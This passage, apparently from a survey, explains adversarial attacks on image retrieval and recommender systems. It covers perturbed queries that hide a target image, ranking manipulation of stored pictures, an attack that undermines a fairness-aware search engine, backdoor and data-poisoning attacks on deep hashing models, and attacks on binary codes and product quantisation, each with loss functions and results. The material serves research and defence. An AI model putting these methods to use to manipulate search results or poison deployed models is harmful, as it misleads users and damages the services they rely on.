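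The tensor version is also the slowest. It ran for 1,000 rounds, and when optimised for several sizes on AlexNet, it took 68 seconds per picture on one graphics card. The simplest descriptor attack took 1.9 seconds.

### Results on a known network

Tolias and colleagues ran the attack on four benchmarks. They used the first 50 queries from each of Holidays, a set of holiday photographs, and Copydays, a set of edited copies. They also used all 70 queries from each of the revised Oxford and Paris sets, which contain 4,993 and 6,322 database pictures. *Revisiting Oxford and Paris* (Radenović, Iscen and colleagues, 2018) had relabelled these two sets. Tolias and colleagues used its medium difficulty level, which counts both easy and hard views of a landmark as relevant and ignores unclear ones.

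The networks were AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, trained to classify photographs but not tuned for retrieval, so even the true queries have modest scores. Each query picture served as a target, and the carrier was usually the same flower picture.

Retrieved pictures count as correct if they are relevant to the hidden target, so a perfect attack leaves mAP unchanged. The table shows AlexNet's mAP on revisited Paris with the true queries, and how many points it fell when the altered flower picture replaced them. The engine processed pictures at 1,024 pixels, the size used in the attack.

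| Engine's pooling | True query | Lost: generalised-mean descriptor | Lost: several descriptors | Lost: histogram | Lost: tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised mean | 41.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 37.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 32.9 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Regional maximum | 44.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum | 38.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

When the attacker knew the network and image size, and either knew the pooling method or used a loss that covered several, querying with the altered flower instead of the chosen image lowered mAP by less than one point. The attack optimised for generalised-mean pooling lost 4.4 points against average pooling, so guessing the pooling method wrong weakens the attack somewhat. On the same benchmark, attacks optimised for several image sizes at once did slightly worse at full size, losing 1.2 points on AlexNet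 and between 0.4 and 1.9 on ResNet-18 with generalised-mean pooling.

The distortion weight $\lambda$ balances similarity to the tower against similarity to the flower. The table gives averages for the histogram version on AlexNet. Distortion is the mean squared change on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column shows it as a typical change per pixel value.

| $\lambda$ | Cosine similarity to target | Distortion | Typical change, out of 255 |
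|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.0177 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.0083 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.0026 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.0008 | 7 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 halves the distortion with almost no effect on how well the attack works. At a weight of 10, the flower's descriptor is about 40 degrees from the tower's, more than enough to reorder the results in the circle example. A visibly damaged flower is acceptable to a user who only wants to hide the tower, but not to a dishonest company that alters a customer's photograph on its way to a shopping site, because the customer might notice.

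### When the engine resizes or whitens

Shrinking a picture can turn fine detail into something different. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) call this aliasing in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* and describe blurring before shrinking as the standard remedy. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 100, a program that halves the row by keeping every second pixel produces all 0s or all 100s, depending on where it starts. If the program averages neighbouring pixels first, it produces 50s.

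Software libraries resize images differently. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) compared common routines for shrinking the same face photograph from 1,024 to 299 pixels, and a network produced different activations for each version.

During the optimisation, Tolias and colleagues blur the picture slightly before shrinking it. This favours coarser changes, which are more likely to survive resizing. The blur has a standard deviation of 0.6 pixels when a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks to 512. The user uploads the unblurred result.

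The benefit is largest when the engine works at a size that the attacker did not optimise for. These are mAP scores on revisited Paris for the histogram version on ResNet-18:

| Engine's picture size | True query | Attack without blur | Attack with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| 768 | 48.0 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| 512 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 37.8 |

At 512 pixels, blurring reduces the loss from 21 points to about 12. On Holidays at the same size, it reduces the loss from 17.1 points to 4.9. But on revisited Oxford at 768 pixels, it increases the loss from 3.7 points to 5.3.

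Optimising for many image sizes together works better than optimising for one. Spacing those sizes logarithmically helped against engines that shrink pictures heavily but made the attack less effective at larger sizes.

None of these attacks accounts for whitening, so Tolias and colleagues added it to an AlexNet engine. It made little difference at full size, where the true queries scored 47.5 and the altered flowers 47.3. At 768 pixels the scores were 48.0 and 42.9, a gap of 5.1 points, compared with less than one point at that size without whitening. Whitening therefore seems to magnify small mismatches that resizing introduces.

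### A network the attacker does not have

The attack failed when the engine used a network that the attack had not been optimised against. Tolias and colleagues optimised the flower image against AlexNet and ResNet-18 together, then submitted it to an engine built on VGG-16. On the revisited Paris benchmark, mAP fell from 54.0 with the true queries to 6.6 with the flower image.

Such a fall means that the concealed query failed, though it would be a great success for an untargeted attack. The user wanted the tower's results, but the engine returned almost none of them. VGG-16 presumably still placed the picture near other flowers. The other benchmarks showed the same failure. On Holidays, for instance, the score fell from 85.7 to 13.1. The altered flowers did work on the two networks used to make them, where the score on revisited Paris fell by only 5.5 points with AlexNet and 0.8 with ResNet-18.

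The untargeted attacks that transferred well had an easier task because they only had to move the descriptor away from its starting point in the hidden network, which can be done in many directions. A targeted attack has to bring the descriptor close to one particular point. Sabour and colleagues found a similar gap in classifiers. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the pictures made on one network, but they usually did not assign the guide picture's class. Tolias and colleagues combined only two networks and tested on one unseen network, so their result doesn't rule out transfer with a larger or better-chosen set.

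### Why a small move can be enough

*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) traces the weakness of image search to two causes. Small changes to a picture can move its descriptor a long way, and a small shift in the descriptor can change its nearest neighbours. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) set out a mathematical theory of the second cause in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

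Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If points lie evenly on a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. Since $4 = 2^2$, the local intrinsic dimensionality is 2. If doubling the radius multiplies the number by $2^\ell$, it is $\ell$. With $F(r)$ for the probability that a random database point lies within distance $r$, the exact definition is

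$$\ell = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

This number can be much smaller than the number of components in a descriptor. In Furon's measurements on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, descriptors with 2,048 components often had values above 30. On a collection of a billion web pictures, with 96-component descriptors, the values were often below 5.

Now suppose that a query's nearest neighbour is at distance $t$ and its hundredth at distance $s$. There is one point within $t$ and there are a hundred within $s$, so $(t/s)^\ell$ is roughly 1/100. On a flat surface, the nearest neighbour is only a tenth as far away as the hundredth. With $\ell = 50$, it is 91% as far away. All hundred neighbours are then at nearly the same distance, and the last can overtake the first by moving 9% of the way to the query. In general, moving a point from rank $k$ to rank $j$ takes a fraction

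$$\delta \approx 1 - \left(\frac{j}{k}\right)^{1/\ell}$$

of its distance to the query. For large $\ell$ this is about $\ln(k/j)/\ell$, so doubling the dimensionality halves the necessary move.

In a targeted query attack the query moves instead, and its distances to all the other pictures change too. A 2016 report version of the paper proves a bound for this case. Let $z$ be the query's $k$-th neighbour. If the query moves straight towards $z$ by a fraction $\delta$ of the distance between them, then $z$ becomes its expected nearest neighbour when

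$$\delta \geq 1 - (2k)^{-2/\ell} + \epsilon$$

for a small $\epsilon$, a $\delta$ below one half and a large enough database. The proof places one ball around the original query and another around $z$, each just large enough to contain half a database point on average. Once the query has moved far enough, the ball around its new position that reaches $z$ fits inside the other two combined. It therefore contains at most one point on average.

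The table applies both formulas to bringing the hundredth neighbour into first place, leaving out $\epsilon$.

| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Move of the stored point | Sufficient move of the query |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 41% |
| 30 | 14% | 30% |
| 50 | 9% | 19% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |

The most important assumption is that the attacker can move the query's descriptor to any point on the straight line to its target. The theory covers changes to descriptors, not pixels, and Furon notes that there may be no picture that produces the required descriptor. If there is one, the theory doesn't show how to find it or how different it looks from the original. Evidence that pixel changes can control a descriptor this precisely comes from experiments such as those with the flower, and only for the networks tested.

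The theory also assumes Euclidean distance, a smooth distribution of points and a database that grows without limit while the rank $k$ stays fixed. A flower and a tower may be thousands of ranks apart, so the bound may not apply to such a pair. The result concerns expected ranks, so a particular database can be an exception. Amsaleg and colleagues tested the bound on a billion SIFT descriptors, and only 22 of 10,000 queries needed a larger move than it specifies. On two smaller collections of neural descriptors, many queries needed a larger move than the bound specifies, but the necessary move still shrank as dimensionality rose.

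The journal version, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), applies the theory to retrieval and also covers queries that move away from a picture, as in untargeted attacks. Furon later showed that a move slightly larger than the theoretical amount succeeds only with some probability, whereas the journal version had stated that it would certainly succeed.

Furon's formula for that probability closely fitted six large collections, but in three of them it underestimated the move needed to reach first place, probably because some queries had a few true matches or near-copies much closer than everything else. An attacker can easily outrank many loosely similar pictures, but outranking a near-copy of the query takes a much longer move, even when the local intrinsic dimensionality is high.

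## Raising, lowering and planting images in the database

Strangers can often add pictures to the database, because shops accept product photographs from sellers and search engines collect pictures from the web. However, *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), which covers systems that work out where a photograph was taken by comparing it with stored views, assumes that outsiders cannot change those views. Attackers who can change the database have an advantage, because according to the theory in the previous section, a stored picture needs only about half the move that is sufficient for a query.

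### From a wanted order to a loss

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, start from the order that the attacker wants. If a seller's perturbed picture $\tilde{c}$ is to come first for a query $q$, then every other picture $x$ in the database has to satisfy

$$d(q, \tilde{c}) < d(q, x)$$

The picture's rank is one more than the number of these inequalities that fail. That number changes in jumps, so the attack adds up the amounts by which the inequalities fail. A satisfied inequality adds nothing, and a failed one adds $d(q, \tilde{c}) - d(q, x)$. A function of this shape, zero up to a point and then rising in a straight line, is a hinge loss. Summing over all rivals and all chosen queries gives the raising loss shown in the first section. To push a competitor's picture down, the attacker reverses the inequalities:

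$$L_{\text{lower}} = \sum_{q}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\ d(q, x) - d(q, \tilde{c})\big)$$

In the circle example, picture A is at 10 degrees and ranks first, with a lowering loss of 1.46. If the attacker turns it to 40 degrees, it drops behind B and the loss falls to 0.60. The remaining loss comes from C, which A still ranks ahead of.

A query attack uses the same inequalities, but the attacker perturbs the query and chooses a set $C$ of stored pictures to move:

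$$L_{\text{raise}} = \sum_{c \in C}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\ d(\tilde{q}, c) - d(\tilde{q}, x)\big)$$

Swapping the two distances gives the version that lowers them.

In a candidate attack, the rivals only determine how much weight each query gets. The distance $d(q, x)$ doesn't depend on the seller's picture, so every failed inequality for a given query has the same gradient. With a single query, this weight has no effect, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The seller's picture moves towards the query until it ranks first. A seller who cares about one query therefore needs the network and that query, but not the rest of the database.

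### One query or many

Zhou and colleagues measured rank as a percentile, where 0 is the top of the list and 100 the bottom. To test raising a picture, they chose queries at random, so it started at about 50 on average. To test lowering one, they chose queries close to the picture, so it started at about 2. The table gives the average percentile after a white-box attack on networks without a defence. The product figures come from the 2020 paper and the others from Zhou and colleagues' 2021 extension.

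| Pictures | Budget, out of 255 | Raised, 1 query | Raised, 10 queries | Lowered, 1 query | Lowered, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 77 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 8 | 31.7 | 38.9 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 77 | 1.0 | 22.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Cars (CARS196) | 2 | 0.5 | 26.6 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Products (Stanford Online Products) | about 3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
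| Products (Stanford Online Products) | about 15 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The digit and clothing images are greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, and the attack needs large pixel changes to move them far. The car and product photographs enter the network in colour at 224 by 224 pixels. This gives the attacker about 150,000 values to change instead of 784, and a change of two or three levels is enough.

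Raising a picture becomes much harder as the number of queries grows. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 77, a picture reaches percentile 1.0 for one query but averages 22.8 over ten. This is because a picture cannot be close to two queries that are far from each other. Suppose the stored pictures lie evenly around a circle and the two queries are 120 degrees apart. Wherever the seller's picture lies, its angles to the two queries add up to at least 120 degrees, so its average percentile can't be better than 33. If the queries are 10 degrees apart, its average percentile can reach 3.

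Lowering follows the same rule on the circle. The best average an attacker can reach is 97 for queries 10 degrees apart and 67 for queries 120 degrees apart. As Zhou and colleagues explain, lowering barely weakens in the table because the queries were all near the picture, and so near one another, and a single move takes the picture away from all of them. The two halves of the table therefore cannot be compared fairly. A handbag seller wants to rise in searches for handbags, which lie close together, and would probably do much better than the figures for ten random queries.

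One exception fits this account. On the product photographs with a budget of 2, the 2021 paper found that lowering weakened from 55.7 for one query to 41.2 for ten. That collection has only about five pictures of each product, so the queries nearest to a picture still show many different products. On Fashion-MNIST, the nearest queries probably come mostly from one of its ten classes.

The 2020 results for product photographs are harder to explain, because a picture could reach percentile 1.5 on average for ten random queries. One possible reason is the length of the descriptors. The 2021 paper scales them all to length 1, and the 2020 paper does not mention doing so for this model, which ranks by Euclidean distance. If lengths are free, a picture can move to the middle of the cloud of descriptors, where it is closer to most queries than most of its rivals are. (A picture that is a neighbour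 of very many queries is a hub, which matters again in joint image-text search.)

A good percentile can still mean a low position in the list. Fashion-MNIST has 10,000 test pictures, so percentile 1.0 is about the hundredth place, and few shoppers would scroll that far. Percentile 22.8 is beyond the two-thousandth place. The attack over ten queries does find a compromise among them, though, because a picture that came first for one query and stayed at percentile 50 for the other nine would average 45, much worse than 22.8.

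These figures also assume that the attacker has access to the network. In the 2020 paper's transfer test on MNIST, perturbations made on a small network raised a digit only to percentile 31.3 on a ResNet-18, and lowered one only from 2.1 to 9.3. With full access to the small network, the same attacks raised a digit to 2.1 and lowered one to 93.9. A universal pattern raised new pictures from percentile 50 to 18.5.

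### Keeping the other results in place

A query attack can easily give itself away. If a dishonest advertiser perturbs a shopper's photograph of a lamp to promote one product, the page may fill with shelves and toasters. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss. Let $C_{\text{SP}}$ be the five pictures that rank highest for the original query, leaving out the ones the attacker wants to move. The attacker then minimises

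$$L = L_{\text{attack}}(\tilde{q}, C) + \xi\, L_{\text{raise}}(\tilde{q}, C_{\text{SP}})$$

The second term rises when other pictures overtake these five, and the weight $\xi$ sets how much it counts. The 2020 paper tested several weights on MNIST, with one chosen picture and a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives percentiles after the attack.

| Weight $\xi$ | Raising: chosen picture | Raising: the five others | Lowering: chosen picture | Lowering: the five others |
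|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 55.5 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Without the extra term, the attack almost reaches its goal but pushes the five other results far down the list. With a weight of 100, those results stay near the top, but the attack is much weaker. Lowering an image is affected more than raising one, because the image to be lowered starts among the query's best matches and so lies close to the five that have to stay. Moving the query away from that image also moves it away from the five.

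In the 2021 version, the weight grows exponentially as the five pictures fall in the ranking. As a result, a bigger budget unexpectedly made the attack weaker on the car photographs. When lowering one picture, the attack moved it to percentile 10.0 with a budget of 2 but only to 3.8 with a budget of 8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger changes disturb the five pictures sooner, and the optimiser then uses its steps to restore their ranks.

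The dramatic figures for query attacks apply only when the attacker doesn't mind being noticed. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 77, the 2021 attack raised a chosen image to percentile 0.5 without the extra term that makes the attack less noticeable, and only to 40.3 with it.

### Promotion without a query

Recommender systems also rank pictures that outsiders supply, but a user's history takes the place of the query. Many of them learn from purchases or clicks, which a new product doesn't have. This is the cold-start problem, and one remedy is to compute the new product's vector from its photograph. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) gives the usual score for user $u$ and item $i$ as

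$$s(u, i) = \langle h(u), z_i \rangle$$

where $h(u)$ encodes the user's history, $z_i$ is the item's vector, and the brackets stand for the inner product. Most attacks on recommenders invent fake users who like the item. A new item has no history to falsify, so the attacker perturbs its content instead.

Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson, two of the three researchers behind PIRE, made this case in *Adversarial Item Promotion* (2021). They placed the vulnerability at the core of recommenders that use images to solve the cold-start problem. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) explains why the opportunity is so common. Shops can rarely photograph their whole catalogue, so they let suppliers send their own pictures, which the suppliers can alter first. The paper also covers attackers who do not have the model. Later attacks use diffusion models to generate the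 altered photographs, and *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines visual perturbations with user interactions.

Recommenders that score items by inner product may make it easier to promote an item to many people than image search does. If the recommender does not fix the length of $z_i$, doubling that length doubles the item's score for every user, so the item rises for everyone whose score for it was already positive, however different their tastes are. This cannot happen when descriptors have length 1.

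### Perturbed pictures in a fair search engine

An attacker can also favour a whole group of pictures. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022), in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a search engine they had built, which takes text queries and is designed to show a fair mix of people. A retrieval model first finds and scores pictures that match the text. A re-ranking algorithm developed at Shopify then rebuilds the list from the top, balancing each picture's relevance against how much it differs from those already chosen. The algorithm compares pictures by their descriptors, without using labels for skin colour or gender.

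The attacker in this study runs a website whose pictures end up in the engine's database, but knows neither the retrieval model nor the fairness re-ranking algorithm. The attacker trains a generator to perturb photographs so that a race and gender classifier mistakes one group for another, and relies on the perturbation also misleading the re-ranking algorithm. The perturbation budget was 10 levels out of 255.

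The test collection had 8,692 photographs, each of one person, including 5,216 of light-skinned men and only 226 of dark-skinned women. Ghosh and colleagues searched it for "Tennis Player", "Person eating Pizza" and "Person at table", and each search returned between 75 and 131 pictures.

To measure the effect, they assumed that the first result gets 36% of a user's attention and each later result gets 64% as much as the one before it, so the tenth gets less than 1%. They then took the percentage change in average attention for light-skinned men and subtracted the change for the group that fared worst. If light-skinned men gained 20% and another group lost 10%, the difference would be 30 percentage points.

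When the attacker controlled 20% of the pictures matching a query, this gap was about 30 points compared with the fairly ranked list. When they controlled all of them, it exceeded 50 points for some list lengths. The results' relevance score never changed by more than 0.7%, so someone monitoring only relevance would not have noticed the attack. For the pizza query, the attacker needed about 35 pictures to control half of the results.

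All versions of the attack favoured light-skinned men, even the one that made them look dark-skinned to the classifier. A simplified example shows why. Twelve people match a query, eight light-skinned and four dark-skinned, and the six most relevant are all light-skinned. A proportional top six would include two dark-skinned people. If the classifier labels two of the dark-skinned people as light-skinned, the algorithm counts only two dark-skinned people in twelve and moves just one of them up. If the classifier instead labels four of the light-skinned people in the top six as dark-skinned, the list already appears to have the right mix, and nobody moves up. Both kinds of mistake hurt the minority, and Ghosh and colleagues found no way to make the attack favour a minority group.

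The effect varied by query and was largest for tennis players, where the original results were the most unequal. The study used only three queries and a small database and did not test a commercial engine, so its figures are a poor guide to what would happen on one. But the attack succeeded without any access to the system, a better result than the transfer tests on MNIST suggested. Its goal is also easier, because it needs to shift the average position of a group without having to move any particular picture to the top.

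### Supplying the training images

The attacks described so far leave the network unchanged. An attacker who can influence what the network learns doesn't need to move any descriptor at search time, because the trained network already maps certain queries to the wrong part of descriptor space. Researchers have mostly studied this on deep hashing models, whose owners retrain them as new pictures arrive.

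Most of these attacks install a backdoor. The model works normally unless a query contains a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, in which case it returns pictures from a class the attacker chose. The usual measure is t-MAP, the mean average precision with the attacker's class counted as the right answer. A t-MAP of 100% means every result belongs to that class.

*BadHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who supplies less than 1% of the training pictures and doesn't know the network. A generator gives each picture its own faint trigger, and the attacker must later add such a trigger to the queries. With 64-bit codes, t-MAP on 100 classes of ImageNet averaged 89% for models trained with CSQ, a hashing method that gathers each class tightly around one code, and 86% for HashNet, an older method. On MS-COCO, where a photograph can have several labels, the averages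 were 55% for CSQ and 81% for HashNet. Results varied widely between target classes, and one test with computers as the target reached only 24%. Accuracy on ordinary queries hardly changed.

Backdoors designed for classifiers work less well on hashing models. In the same study, a well-known classifier backdoor reached a t-MAP of 52% on ImageNet, while BadHash reached 91% with at most a fifth as many poisoned images. Hu and colleagues explain that a classifier backdoor only has to move the triggered image across a class boundary, where it can be in a separate cluster. In retrieval, the triggered image has to be close to the target images, or the engine will return something else.

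The BadHash paper describes its attack as the first backdoor attack on deep hashing, but *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (2021) had appeared the year before. Both papers describe their attacks as clean-label, meaning that the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels and so look harmless to someone checking the data. *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, however, classes BadHash among the attacks that change labels.

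In *DarkHash*, Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can obtain the finished model but has none of the victim's training pictures. The attacker downloads the model from a sharing site, trains it a little further on unrelated pictures and uploads the altered copy. To trigger the attack, a query needs a visible patch in one corner. Across 120 combinations of data, network, hashing method and code length, t-MAP averaged about 80%. On one dataset, DarkHash averaged 84% over six models, while BadHash and the 2021 attack, which had access to the training data, both averaged 81%.

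The DarkHash average overstates the attack's success for two reasons. First, the attacker cannot choose which of the victim's classes the trigger will lead to. They find out by sending test queries, and t-MAP is then calculated for whichever class came up. Second, in a quarter of the 120 tests, the supposedly unrelated pictures and the victim's pictures both came from ImageNet. When the attacker trained on pure noise instead, t-MAP was between 43% and 61%. Some of the altered models were also noticeably worse at ordinary searches. The mAP of one with 16-bit codes fell from 73% to 45%, a drop that a user could detect by comparing the model's results with published figures.

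PADHASH, the attack in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, needs no trigger. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph that somebody else has posted, and once the poisoned model is deployed, anyone who searches with that photograph gets results from a class the attacker chose. The attacker must first query the existing engine to collect images for a surrogate model, then get a few perturbed but correctly labelled images into the next round of training. In the main tests, the attacker also knows the network's architecture.

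On 100 ImageNet classes, 65 poisoned pictures (0.05% of the training set) gave success rates between 66% and 90%. On CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the rates were between 39% and 78% with 0.25% poisoned. Without poisoning, the rates were below 2%. The model's mAP on other queries stayed within a percentage point of the original, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The chosen photograph still worked after JPEG compression.

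An attempt counted as a success if more than 30% of the top 40 results came from the attacker's class, so 13 pictures were enough even if the other 27 were correct. That threshold is lenient for promoting a product but strict if the planted pictures are violent. The success rates can't be compared directly with t-MAP, but the study also tested BadHash by the same criterion. With 0.05% of the ImageNet pictures poisoned, BadHash succeeded in 1% of attempts on CSQ models and 20% on models trained with a third method, DPN, compared with 78% and 83% for PADHASH. With 0.5% poisoned, BadHash reached 83% and 95%. BadHash needs more poisoned pictures, but its trigger works on any query the attacker sends, whereas PADHASH prepares its poison for one particular photograph.

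PADHASH succeeds less often when the attacker has to guess the target's architecture. With a surrogate built from four networks, it succeeded in 35% to 36% of attempts on a ResNet-34 and 16% to 20% on a VGG-11, neither of which was in the surrogate. It succeeded in only 22% of attempts on a VGG-16, although the surrogate included that network.

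## Attacks on learned binary codes

An attacker who cannot poison a hashing model's training can still perturb an image and submit it to the unpoisoned model. The approach resembles the attacks on real-valued descriptors, but it is harder because most small pixel changes flip no bits, so the code itself gives PGD no useful gradient.

### From network outputs to bits

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, describe the usual design of a deep hashing model. A network already trained on photographs extracts the features, and a new final layer, the hash layer, turns them into $K$ numbers, one for each bit. With $f(x)$ for these numbers, the code of a picture $x$ is

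$$b(x) = \mathrm{sign}(f(x))$$

A positive number becomes +1 and a negative one −1. Outputs of 2.3, −0.4, −1.7 and 0.9 give the code +--+.

Writing the bits as +1 and −1 leads to a simple formula for Hamming distance. Suppose two codes $a$ and $b$ differ in $D$ of their $K$ places. Each matching pair of bits multiplies to +1 and each differing pair to −1, so the inner product is $(K - D) - D$, and

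$$D = \frac{K - a^\top b}{2}$$

The codes ++-+ and +--+ have an inner product of 2, so their Hamming distance is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Raising the inner product of two codes therefore brings them closer, and the inner product changes smoothly if the entries can take any value between −1 and +1.

The sign function outputs −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump at zero, where it is undefined. Training and attacks both need nonzero slopes. During training, the model therefore replaces the sign function with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. It switches back to the sign function to compute codes for search.

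### Why the gradient nearly vanishes

Attackers also use tanh, but on a trained model it often has almost no slope. Training pushes the outputs away from zero so that rounding them to +1 or −1 loses little information, and tanh is nearly flat at those values. To avoid this, attackers can multiply the output by a small factor $\alpha$ before applying tanh.

| Output of the hash layer | Slope of tanh(z) | Slope of tanh(0.1z) |
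|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.00018 | 0.079 |

At an output of 5, scaling by 0.1 makes the slope of tanh about 430 times larger. The input to tanh becomes 0.5, where the slope is 0.786, and the chain rule multiplies this slope by 0.1.

Each pixel's gradient is a sum over all the bits, and PGD uses only the sign of that sum. The bits' relative weights therefore matter, even though the gradient's overall size does not. Without scaling, a bit with an output of 0.5 has about 4,300 times as much weight as a bit with an output of 5, so the bits that are hardest to flip have almost no effect on the attack. With scaling, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

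### HAG, the first attack on deep hashing

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search*, introduced hash adversary generation (HAG), an untargeted attack. It pushes the code of the perturbed query away from the code of the original $x_0$. In essence, it minimises

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{K}\, b(x_0)^\top \tanh(\alpha f(x))$$

This loss approaches −1 when every bit has flipped. Unlike the cosine loss for real-valued descriptors, it has a nonzero gradient at the original picture, because it compares exact bits with tanh values that fall short of them, such as 0.46 for an output of 5 with $\alpha = 0.1$. Moving any output towards zero lowers the loss, so the attack doesn't need a random start.

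Bai and colleagues later tested HAG on 100 classes of ImageNet with 48-bit codes. It cut mAP from 67.8 to 3.9, while random noise within the same budget left it at 66.7. An attack can do this by flipping only about half the bits. Two random 48-bit codes differ in 24 places on average, so a query with half its bits flipped is roughly as far from its relevant pictures as from any others.

### Product quantisation

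Some engines instead compress descriptors with product quantisation, which cuts a descriptor into several pieces and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed list of typical pieces, called centroids. The engine stores only the index numbers of the chosen centroids. With four pieces and 16 centroids for each, every index number takes four bits, so the whole picture takes 16 bits.

Choosing the closest centroid is as abrupt as taking a sign. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, replaced the choice with probabilities that change smoothly:

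$$p_{mk} = \frac{e^{\langle z_m,\, c_{mk}\rangle}}{\sum_{k'} e^{\langle z_m,\, c_{mk'}\rangle}}$$

Here $z_m$ is the $m$-th piece of the descriptor and $c_{mk}$ is the $k$-th centroid for that piece. The simplest attack lowers the probability of the centroid that the original query chose. This can achieve little if another centroid is nearly identical. Suppose three centroids have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first two lie close together. Lowering the first may just promote the second, and the results hardly change. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried pushing the whole set of probabilities away from the original set, by minimising $\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log \hat p_{mk}$, where $\hat p$ belongs to the perturbed query. (This loss is flat at the original picture, so it does need a random start.)

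The attacks used five PGD steps with a budget of 8 against an AlexNet model with 16-bit codes. On CIFAR-10, attacking the descriptor and ignoring the quantisation cut mAP from 81.0 to 27.5, attacking the chosen centroid cut it to 13.7, and attacking all the probabilities cut it to 12.3. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a random list would score about 10, and both centroid attacks nearly reached that level. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with several labels each, the same three attacks cut mAP from 65.7 to 47.7, 31.5 and 28.9. Most of the improvement over the plain descriptor attack came from taking the quantisation into account, rather than from attacking all the probabilities instead of the chosen centroid. The plain attack might also have come closer to the other two with more than five steps.

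Code length had little effect on transfer. On AlexNet, queries made for 16-bit codes reduced the mAP of a 36-bit model to 17.0, and queries made for that model reduced it to 17.2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the centroids, which summarise the same descriptors in both models. The network had a much larger effect. Queries made on ResNet-34 cut ResNet-50's mAP from 87.1 to 33.8, but VGG-16's only from 83.6 to 60.0. *Adversarial Examples Generation for Deep Product Quantization Networks on Image Retrieval* (2023) extends this work.

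### DHTA and the majority vote

To make a query return pictures of a chosen class, the attacker needs a target code. The obvious choice is the code of one picture from that class, much as the flower picture described earlier imitated one photograph of a tower. But the chosen picture may be an unusual one whose code lies far from the rest of its class. The deep hashing targeted attack (DHTA) of Bai and colleagues instead looks for a code that is close to a whole set of reference pictures. With $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for their codes, it minimises the average distance

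$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(h, h_i)$$

A majority vote in each place gives the best possible $h$, which Bai and colleagues call the anchor code. Here is the vote for three four-bit codes:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Total distance to the three codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | + | + | - | + | 3 |
| Second picture | + | - | - | + | 4 |
| Third picture | - | + | - | - | 5 |
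| Vote | + | + | - | + | 3 |

An attacker who used only the third picture as a reference would aim for a code with a total distance of 5 instead of 3. In this example the vote matches the first picture's code, but voting can also produce a code that no picture has. The codes +--, -+- and --+ give ---, which has a total distance of 3, while each of those three codes has a total distance of 4.

No code has a smaller total Hamming distance to the $n$ codes than the one chosen by majority vote in each place. Hamming distance adds up over the places, so each place can be chosen separately. If $P$ of the $n$ codes have a plus in some place, choosing plus there adds $n - P$ to the total and choosing minus adds $P$. The more common value therefore adds less, and in a tie both values add the same amount.

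With the anchor code $h_a$ in hand, the attacker perturbs the query to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{K}\, h_a^\top \tanh(\alpha f(x))$$

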